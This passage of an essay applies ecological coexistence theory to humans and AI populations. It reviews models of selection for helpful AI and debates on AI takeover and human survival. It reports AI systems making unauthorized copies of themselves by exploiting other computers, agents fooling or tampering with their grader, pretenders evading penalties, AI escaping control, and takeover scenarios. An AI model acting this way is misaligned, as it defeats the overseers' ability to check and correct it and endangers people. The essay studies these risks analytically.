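That first step is not always needed. Repeating the invasion test under warmer conditions is enough to find out whether a warmer climate would eliminate W. In other cases the terms are too coarse. Some of the reviewers had proposed that plants competing for water coexist through a trade-off between fast growth and tolerance of dry soil. Testing this required a model of the plants' physiology, because niche and fitness differences contain no information about the trade-off. McPeek and Abrams therefore seem right about what counts as a full explanation, though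 this does not make the measurements useless.

### When species help each other

Species can also help each other, as when a shrub shelters seedlings from the sun. In 2022, Simha and others objected that some applications of the theory ruled this out by forcing every interaction to be harmful or neutral, and argued that the theory itself needed to change. In *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2018), Chesson had also named interactions beyond competition as a major challenge.

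Assuming that S cannot help W can reverse a model's prediction. Suppose W is a plant whose population declines at a rate of 0.1 a year in open ground, but S, at its usual density, raises W's growth rate by 0.3. When W is scarce, its population then grows at 0.2 a year among S plants. A model that sets this benefit to zero predicts that W will die out.

The standard formula for overlap also fails when only one species helps the other. If W's effect on S is −0.2, meaning that W helps S, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The invasion test still works, and if S's effect on W remains 0.8, both species can recover from rarity.

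Adler and colleagues reply that the theory can handle helpful interactions, provided the modeled resident populations do not grow without limit. Ellner's method can measure how much help contributes to coexistence, and one of its test cases was a beach grass community whose plants benefit each other. Ecologists can use invasion graphs where species depend on each other so heavily that removing one causes others to disappear. These methods answer the claim that the theory cannot include help, but studies whose models were fitted without allowing for help would still need a new analysis.

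## Whether humans and AI systems can be modelled as competing populations

Applying the theory to AI means treating AI systems as species S, the stronger competitor, and humans as species W. This makes sense only if both are populations with measurable growth rates and share limiting factors. Each population's growth must also depend on its abundance, since otherwise a species could not grow faster when rare. As of late 2026, AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

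### What counts as a population of AI systems

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count only active systems that can help add more active systems, because a stored copy of a model does nothing by itself. The population grows when new systems start up or join faster than others run out of budget, lose access to computers or get shut down. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead count fixed amounts of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several individuals.

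By either definition, an AI population can grow very quickly. In September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI started those agents and paid for them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls this "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update language models, which do not reproduce independently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite laboratory exceptions in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

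Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest five things to check before treating an AI system as an evolving lineage:

- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist
- whether something produces new variants
- whether rewards, markets or the need to avoid shutdown favour some variants over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through cloud services or robots.

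An ordinary commercial chatbot already has several of these properties, but its developer still decides when to start a new version.

Shared limiting factors are harder to find. Data centres use electricity, land and water that people also need, but these do not limit human numbers the way soil water limits a meadow grass. Many of the countries that use the most electricity per person have low birth rates. People also build the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, so for now they mostly help AI populations grow. If AI systems harmed human population growth while people kept helping AI populations grow, niche overlap would be undefined, as it is for any pair in which only one species helps the other. Modellers would have to use the invasion test instead.

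An AI population's growth could slow or speed up as the population gets larger. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow it, much as crowding slows plants. Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources stay plentiful and model the opposite effect, in which agents become better at adding more agents by working together. Suppose a tenth of the agents disappear in each period, and a successful joint attempt doubles the population. The population then grows only if more than a tenth of its attempts succeed. A small group that succeeds one time in twenty would die out, even if a large group that succeeds one time in five would spread. This is a strong Allee effect, so an invasion test on a few agents could wrongly suggest that AI cannot establish itself.

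Ecological models may still be useful even if they fit humans and AI systems imperfectly. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate a new way of assessing AI risk. An indicator can give a useful warning without predicting which population will survive.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Selection may change whether AI systems help or harm people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich summarize his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?*. AI systems differ from each other, some get copied more than others, and the copies keep many of the same features. These are the minimal conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for instance between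 relatives or where favours are returned, and Hendrycks thinks these are unlikely to apply to AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the development of AI looks more like domestication. People choose which systems to copy, can foresee some of the results, and may select for obedience as breeders select for tameness. They argue that even fierce competition between companies need not produce aggressive AI systems. But they accept part of Hendrycks's argument, agreeing that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

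In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They are less confident that breeding is safe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which hardly affect whether people can control the animals. Developers are breeding AI for cognitive ability, which could close "the very gap that enables human control". Many people can also copy and modify freely available models, and some may want systems that deceive or attack.

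Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He also points out that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The crop example is good, but the chess example is weak because a chess program cannot act outside its game.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeders' tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour. Lo and Zhao describe an incident that supports this concern. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. A developer who relied on those grades could easily have copied the wrong agents, although these agents had not evolved in the wild.

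Both sides want to prevent AI from reproducing unsupervised, but they disagree about how close AI is to doing so and how bad it would be. Boudry finds it plausible that some systems will eventually escape, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He agrees with his opponents that imperfect attempts to eradicate such systems would favour the ones best at evading control.

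### How shared failures can favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people, even if helping slows the systems' spread. In their model, a lineage is a group of AI instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as one company's family of models. Its members share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all at once. If people then repair mainly the instances that helped them, a helpful lineage is more likely to recover.

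Time in the model passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between a few months and a year. In a normal cycle, an instance that helps people spends a share c of its resources on doing so and has less left for producing successors. A shared failure strikes with probability p per cycle. People then repair each helpful instance with probability s and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. When s is above one half and people offer nothing except repairs, selection favours the helpful share

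f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

h_A is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, and h_H is people's capacity to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is 0, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term accounts for repairs that go to unhelpful instances by mistake, and the third accounts for the lineage's ability to manage without people.

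Suppose failures have a probability of 0.02 per cycle, helping costs a fifth of an instance's resources, people target repairs perfectly, and the lineage can repair itself at 5 percent of human capacity. Then

f = 0.02/0.2 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.10 − 0.049 = 0.051

Selection therefore favours a lineage whose instances help people about 5 percent of the time. Its log growth rate is about 0.004 per cycle higher than that of a lineage that never helps. It loses about 1 percent of its growth in normal cycles, but about twice as many of its instances recover from a failure. A lineage that always helped would have a log growth rate about 0.16 per cycle lower than one that never did, because failures are too rare for better recovery to make up for the growth lost in normal cycles.

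The helpful share is also easily lost. In this example it falls to zero if the lineage's capacity to repair itself reaches just over 10 percent of human capacity, or if people direct their repairs correctly less than about 96 percent of the time. If people's total repair capacity is fixed and the AI population doubles, each instance gets half as much human help. The ratio h_A/h_H then rises to 0.10 and the helpful share drops to 0.2 percent, even though the technology has not improved.

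People may also stop targeting their repairs, because checking which systems were helpful takes effort and everyone may benefit from the help, even those who don't check. Lo and Zhao model this as a competition between people who check and people who don't, and find that the checkers disappear if the benefits are shared equally.

Rewards in normal times are more powerful than repairs alone. If a reward fully makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours lineages that always help. In the example, with perfect targeting, that would take a reward worth 20 percent of what an instance normally earns. A reward of about 16 percent would raise the helpful share to 40 percent.

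### Human growth when AI is abundant

Even if selection favours some help, it may not favour enough to keep people from dying out. Lo and Zhao write the human growth rate per human generation as

g + L × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

where g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful activity and d is the harm from the rest. L measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI instances become more numerous relative to people. If exposure levels off at L_max, people can keep growing only if the helpful share exceeds

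f_required = (d − g/L_max)/(b + d)

If g is 0.1, b and d are both 0.5, and L_max is 1, the required share is (0.5 − 0.1)/1, or 40 percent. With the 5.1 percent from the example, people's growth rate at full exposure is 0.1 + 0.026 − 0.475, or about −0.35, so the human population would halve roughly every two generations.

This growth rate is effectively an invasion growth rate, because it measures how fast the human population grows when humans are rare relative to AI, the resident. Eight billion people could count as rare if AI instances outnumbered them heavily enough. A resident is normally held at a steady abundance. Here the AI population keeps growing, but the calculation still works because exposure levels off.

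In the example, the human population grows until exposure reaches about 0.22, then starts to shrink. Human population growth today, while AI is scarce, would therefore be weak evidence that people could persist beside a much larger AI population.

The 40 percent threshold decides the outcome only under further conditions. Lo and Zhao assume that AI has already settled at the helpful share selection favours, and that it could outgrow people without any human repairs:

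M × [p ln h_A + (1 − p) ln m] > g

M is the number of AI cycles in a human generation, an estimated 25 to 120, and m is the number of successors that an unhelpful instance produces in a normal cycle. Suppose M is 50 and h_A is 0.05, so that without human repairs a failure leaves one instance in twenty. The condition holds if m is above about 1.07. If it holds and the helpful share is above the required level, both populations grow without limit. If the share is below that level, the human population declines towards zero.

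When people's capacity for repair depends on their numbers, chance can also affect the outcome. More people can provide more repairs, which may favour more help and allow further human growth. But AI may become abundant before this feedback begins. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in their random failures, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 percent of cases. Frequent early failures slowed the growth of AI, which gave people more time. In the worked example, this feedback could not save people, because repairs alone can never raise the helpful share above p/c, or 10 percent.

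### When AI cannot repair itself

The result changes if AI depends fully on people. Setting h_A to zero in the worked example raises the helpful share only to 10 percent, still far below 40 percent. But as the human population shrinks, it becomes less able to repair AI, so each failure destroys more of the AI population and the harm to people falls.

Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot fall to zero in this case, provided that exposure has an upper limit and people's ability to make repairs disappears as their numbers approach zero. In one simulation, the AI population grew and the human population declined until failures made the AI population collapse. The human population then recovered, and the AI population began to grow again. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. In the model, this dependence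 protects people even when the machines provide too little help.

This protection is limited because the proof does not rule out a severe decline. The simulations allow populations to become indefinitely small without reaching zero, but a real population reduced to a few survivors could die out by chance. The protection is also no longer guaranteed once AI has any capacity to repair itself, although AI might need considerable capacity before it could outgrow people unaided.

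### Penalties for unhelpful systems

People can also restrict the spread of AI systems that they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao model this as a cut in the number of successors such a system has, and leave out shared failures and rewards. If people never misjudge a system, helpful AI spreads faster than unhelpful AI whenever this cut is larger than the number of successors a system loses by helping.

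If people sometimes misjudge which systems are helpful, a harsher penalty for unhelpfulness can favour systems that only pretend to help. Suppose helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, pretending to help uses 15 percent, and escaping human control uses 20 percent. If people misjudge one instance in ten, selection favours helpful systems only when the penalty cuts replication by between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty favours openly unhelpful systems. A larger one favours pretenders, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake while successful pretenders avoid the penalty. This gives some support to Müller and colleagues' concern about breeding, though the result depends on the resources each strategy uses.

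If people make AI systems helpful by controlling them, that helpfulness may not last after the control ends. When helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5 percent per cycle, failures are rare, and people repair helpful and unhelpful systems alike, a fully helpful lineage shrinks by about 92 percent relative to an unhelpful one within 50 cycles.

### Weak points of the model

In the main version of the model, instances of the same lineage act independently, so a lineage can have both helpful and unhelpful members. If all instances acted alike in each cycle, a lineage could not protect itself by having a few helpful members, and in the worked example selection would favour no help at all. This is a serious concern because copies of one AI model share the same training.

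Selection can also be very slow. In the example, a lineage with the favoured 5 percent share grows only about 0.4 percent faster per cycle than one that never helps. If it starts out a thousand times less numerous, it needs at least 1,700 cycles on average to catch up, or more than 400 years at four cycles a year. As long as people control AI development, their deliberate changes to each new version would probably matter much more than selection.

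The model also lacks self-limitation, which most of coexistence theory depends on. When people and AI "coexist" in it, both populations grow for ever, so it cannot show how they would divide a finite supply of land or energy. Lo and Zhao specify the benefits and harms to people directly, without modelling the economy that would produce them.

Nobody knows realistic values for most of the model's parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not repair itself and that people offered only repairs. The helpful share exceeded the required share in 2.4 percent of combinations. This rose to 99.7 percent with more favourable ranges for failures, targeting, costs and the required share, and to 36.4 percent with the original ranges and a reward of 20 percent. None of these figures is a probability of human survival. Even p cannot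 be estimated, because there is no suitable record of shared AI failures.

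## Which mechanisms could protect a less capable human population

Lo and Zhao's proof that people cannot die out applies only while AI depends on people for repairs. If AI systems could maintain and copy themselves, people would be in the position of species W and would need the same kinds of protective mechanisms as any weaker competitor. Ecologists worked out these mechanisms for organisms that don't plan or bargain, so applying them to people is an inference from the theory, except where a writer has argued the point.

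### Separate needs

People can persist beside AI if their niche overlap with it is less than their fitness divided by AI's. If AI is a thousand times as fit, the overlap must be below 0.001. In practice, AI would have to run out of something it needs, and stop growing, before it used up what people need. Fitness here counts only what affects population growth, so a machine that is a thousand times better at mathematics is not necessarily a thousand times as fit. But if AI could build its own power stations and chip factories, its fitness advantage would probably be large.

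Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes the hopeful argument that major evolutionary innovations open new niches without closing all the old ones. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some of them moved into animals' guts. Machines don't need the oxygen and organic food that people need, so the two might live on different resources.

However, AI could be more dangerous because it doesn't need oxygen. If its factories polluted the air or overheated the climate, AI would do more harm to people but no more to itself, which would raise both overlap and the fitness ratio. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrialization a more plausible danger than an AI that encloses the Sun.

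People and machines also share land and sunlight. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects AI to get most of its energy on Earth from solar panels, which would take land that people use to grow food. He hopes people will have refuges where panels work poorly, just as grasses escape competition from trees above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. Panels work poorly in wet tropical forests, monsoon belts and the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

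However, solar panels still produce some power under cloud, whereas trees cannot survive above the treeline. AI would have a reason to leave cloudy land alone only if a panel there cost more to make and run than its electricity was worth. Bardi accepts that AI could cover this land too, and relies on AI finding better sites in space.

AI might also stop growing because it wants nothing more. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content with little. In modern coexistence theory, this would mean that AI limits itself more strongly, which lowers both niche overlap and the fitness ratio.

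In 2024, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. A contented AI might also build less contented ones to serve it. This objection is strong because every lineage would have to restrain itself. One that grew by 10 percent a year while the others stayed the same size would be a million times larger in about 145 years.

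### Failures of power or computing

The storage effect could protect people if their population grew well when AI was doing badly and shrank little the rest of the time. AI might do badly because of a collapse in chip production, a long power failure or a fault shared by many copies of the same model.

These failures would have to last a long time, because people reproduce slowly. A week-long power cut would make almost no difference. Suppose the human population shrinks by 1 percent a year while AI is running normally and grows by 2 percent a year, about its fastest rate in history, when AI fails. A ten-year failure would then make up for about 20 normal years, or only four if the population shrank by 5 percent a year in normal times.

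People have a long-lived stage that can survive bad years, since an adult can wait years to have children. But if people could raise no children while AI was running, the population would die out after a few decades without an AI failure. A saved copy of a model is a better resting stage because it needs no food and does not age. AI could regrow from saved copies, as desert annuals do from buried seeds, provided some working machines remained to run them.

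The storage effect also depends on people doing well in years when AI does badly. Those years would probably be bad for people too, because modern farms, hospitals and water systems need electricity and computers. The effect could help communities that managed without this infrastructure, but only if AI failed often and for years at a time.

### Booms and shortages

Relative nonlinearity could help people if AI, when common, made a shared resource fluctuate and people gained more than AI did from the fluctuations. Human biology suggests that fluctuations would hurt people instead, because a food shortage can starve them, while doubling an adequate supply does not double the number of children they have. For example, a population that grows by 2 percent in years of plenty and shrinks by 10 percent in years of shortage would shrink by about 4 percent a year if the two alternated, even if a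 constant supply at the average level would keep it steady.

AI could probably use a glut better than people could, because twice as much electricity can run about twice as many machines. People could store grain to even out the supply, which would reduce their losses without giving them an advantage. Sunlight is also unlikely to produce the predator-prey cycles that let Armstrong and McGehee's two predators coexist, because using more of it today does not reduce tomorrow's supply.

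### Leaving Earth to people

People could survive in a refuge if AI could not grow there or never entered it. They could also survive by reaching new places much faster than AI did, but this is unlikely because robots need no air and software can travel by radio.

Several writers expect AI to leave Earth voluntarily. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argued that people are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AI has the whole universe to expand into. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AI would go where the resources are, according to Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017). According to Bardi, a solar panel in space near Earth receives a continuous 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 after losses. The Moon and asteroids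 also have minerals, which take much less energy to lift from there than from Earth.

Smith recommends developing space faster, so that people and AI compete less for scarce resources. Companies have started doing this on a tiny scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips on 1 October 2026. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they must cool down. SpaceX has filed plans for up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin for 51,600.

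In his essay, Yudkowsky responds to the claim that the solar system is big enough for AI to leave Earth alone. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a structure of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for Earth. But Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, will not give a stranger $77 just because it is the same tiny share of his wealth. An AI would leave the gap only if it wanted something on Earth to survive.

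Space would at least delay competition for resources. An AI industry that used as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun would have to double its energy use about 31 times before it needed all the Sun's output. That would take about 310 years at one doubling per decade, but only 31 at one per year. The Sun would remain an obvious target because, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, it contains most of the mass within four light-years. Soares adds that AI could kill everyone without touching Earth, since the planet would freeze if collectors blocked its sunlight.

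Coexistence theory supports Yudkowsky on this point. The salty ground protected W because S could not grow there, and better land for S elsewhere would not have protected W. A large AI population in space could even make matters worse by sending a steady stream of machines to Earth, just as emigrants from the salty refuge sustained W outside it.

Distance would also make AI harder to supervise. In a prediction recorded by Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a company that goes bankrupt and leaves a robot research colony running in space. He expected the unsupervised robots to become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and a serious problem for people on Earth.

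### Laws and rival AI systems

Restraints that limit AI more than people, and that become stronger as AI becomes more common, could protect people. A flat tax on computing would slow AI by the same amount however common it was, so it would be equalizing at best. A cap on AI's share of land or electricity would be stabilizing, because it would take effect only once AI was common.

The cap would also have to stay enforceable. Unlike a tree's natural enemies, judges and inspectors do not multiply as the thing they restrain does. If AI systems took over their work, the restraint might weaken just as it became necessary. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) makes governance a condition of any lasting mutual benefit between people and AI.

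Whether property law would hold is one of the main disputes in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One commenter argues that AI systems might get rich without overthrowing anyone, because they will start out inside an existing legal system, they can make contracts, and war usually costs more than trade. Another replies that AI systems would eventually produce everything while people lived on dividends and taxes, so the AI systems would only have to agree among themselves to stop paying. The second argument seems better for the long run, because the law would by then depend on the AI systems it was meant to restrain.

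Rival AI systems might restrain each other without protecting people. Suppose one AI system occupies 80 percent of the land people need. If a rival takes half of that land from it, people still have only 20 percent.

Competition could also put any AI that looked after people at a disadvantage. A Scientific American essay describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One meets their every need, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful and may conquer the first. The essay concludes that people should try to stay economically useful. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because a system that developed a few days faster could win a much larger share of everything.

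### Would AI avoid or ignore people?

A more optimistic argument starts from how species with conflicting interests usually live together: they cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore plankton. On this view, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) would probably do some mixture of the three. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so ability alone does not make destruction more likely.

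The argument is right that power need not lead to hostility, but its comparison relies heavily on species that barely compete with people. Jellyfish and plankton do not live on farmland, so their survival shows only that species can coexist when they need few of the same resources, which the theory already predicts. Rainforest species are a closer match for people who share land and sunlight with AI, and human indifference has destroyed many of them. It is also easy to overlook species that people had already wiped out.

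Cooperation would protect people only while their work was worth more than the resources needed to support them. Some economists' arguments for trade rest on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many of them that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and their numbers collapsed.

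### Foresight and deliberate attack

The invasion test assumes that the resident takes no special action against a scarce invader. AI could see a human recovery coming and prevent it. Soares argues that it would have a reason to, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. A commenter answers that AI could guard people instead, since assigning several AI police officers to each person would take a very small share of AI's resources.

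Predators often turn to other prey when one species becomes hard to find, which gives the survivors some relief. An AI deliberately trying to kill everyone could instead search harder as fewer people remained, which would remove the advantage of being rare. Competition coefficients can include the harm done in fights, but the standard equations treat that harm as constant.

People have foresight too, and they are not yet rare. Unlike a meadow grass, they can act before a competitor arrives, by passing laws, building shelters or deciding not to build a dangerous system.

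### Deliberate protection

People protect some endangered species that are of no use to them, and often spend more on a species as it becomes rarer. If AI treated people this way, its help would be a stabilizing mechanism and would count in the invasion test as a benefit from the resident. If a small human population would otherwise shrink by 5 percent a year, the help would have to add more than 5 percentage points to its annual growth rate for the population to grow.

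Christiano argues that keeping humans alive would take so few of AI's resources that even a faint preference for doing so could be enough. He guesses that AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes they hardly care about. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a similar estimate. Keeping people alive would probably delay AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain.

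Waiting could set an AI back much further in a race. If AI industries doubled in size every year, a month's delay would leave one about 6 percent smaller than its rival. If they doubled every month, it would be half the size. A delay that would be trivial for a single dominant AI could therefore ruin one of several competitors. Redwood Research lists such a race among the cases in which a slight preference would fail to protect humans, along with cases in which the AI is impatient or never gets round to a very minor goal.

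The other dispute is whether AI would care about people at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. It might also care about something that only resembles people, and replace them with a version it preferred. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care could provide for people even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

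Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, as commenters on Yudkowsky's essay point out. Yudkowsky answers that people like Arnault give to causes of their own choosing and are unlikely to choose a particular stranger. But people would differ from a stranger because they would have created the AI and would be asking to keep a planet they already had. This makes it more plausible than Yudkowsky allows that AI would have some concern for people, though nobody has shown how to make that concern reliable.

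Redwood Research estimates about an 85 percent chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough to keep them alive. After allowing for deaths during the takeover, it estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. These are rough guesses, and one reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

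### Surviving in small numbers

A species can pass the invasion test and still be very rare. Suppose Earth could support 10 billion people without AI, and AI reduces their maximum growth rate by 99 percent. If people have almost no effect on AI, then under the Lotka–Volterra equations their population would settle at about 100 million. If the reduction were 99.9999 percent, it would settle at about 10,000, and a single epidemic could kill everyone.

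The theory also counts any lasting population as coexistence, no matter how its members live. Bardi imagines a smaller human population that keeps the cooler parts of Earth, farms the land and recycles metal from the ruins of today's cities. Redwood Research describes a harsher case where AI boils the oceans and destroys the rest of the living world but keeps some people alive in a shelter.
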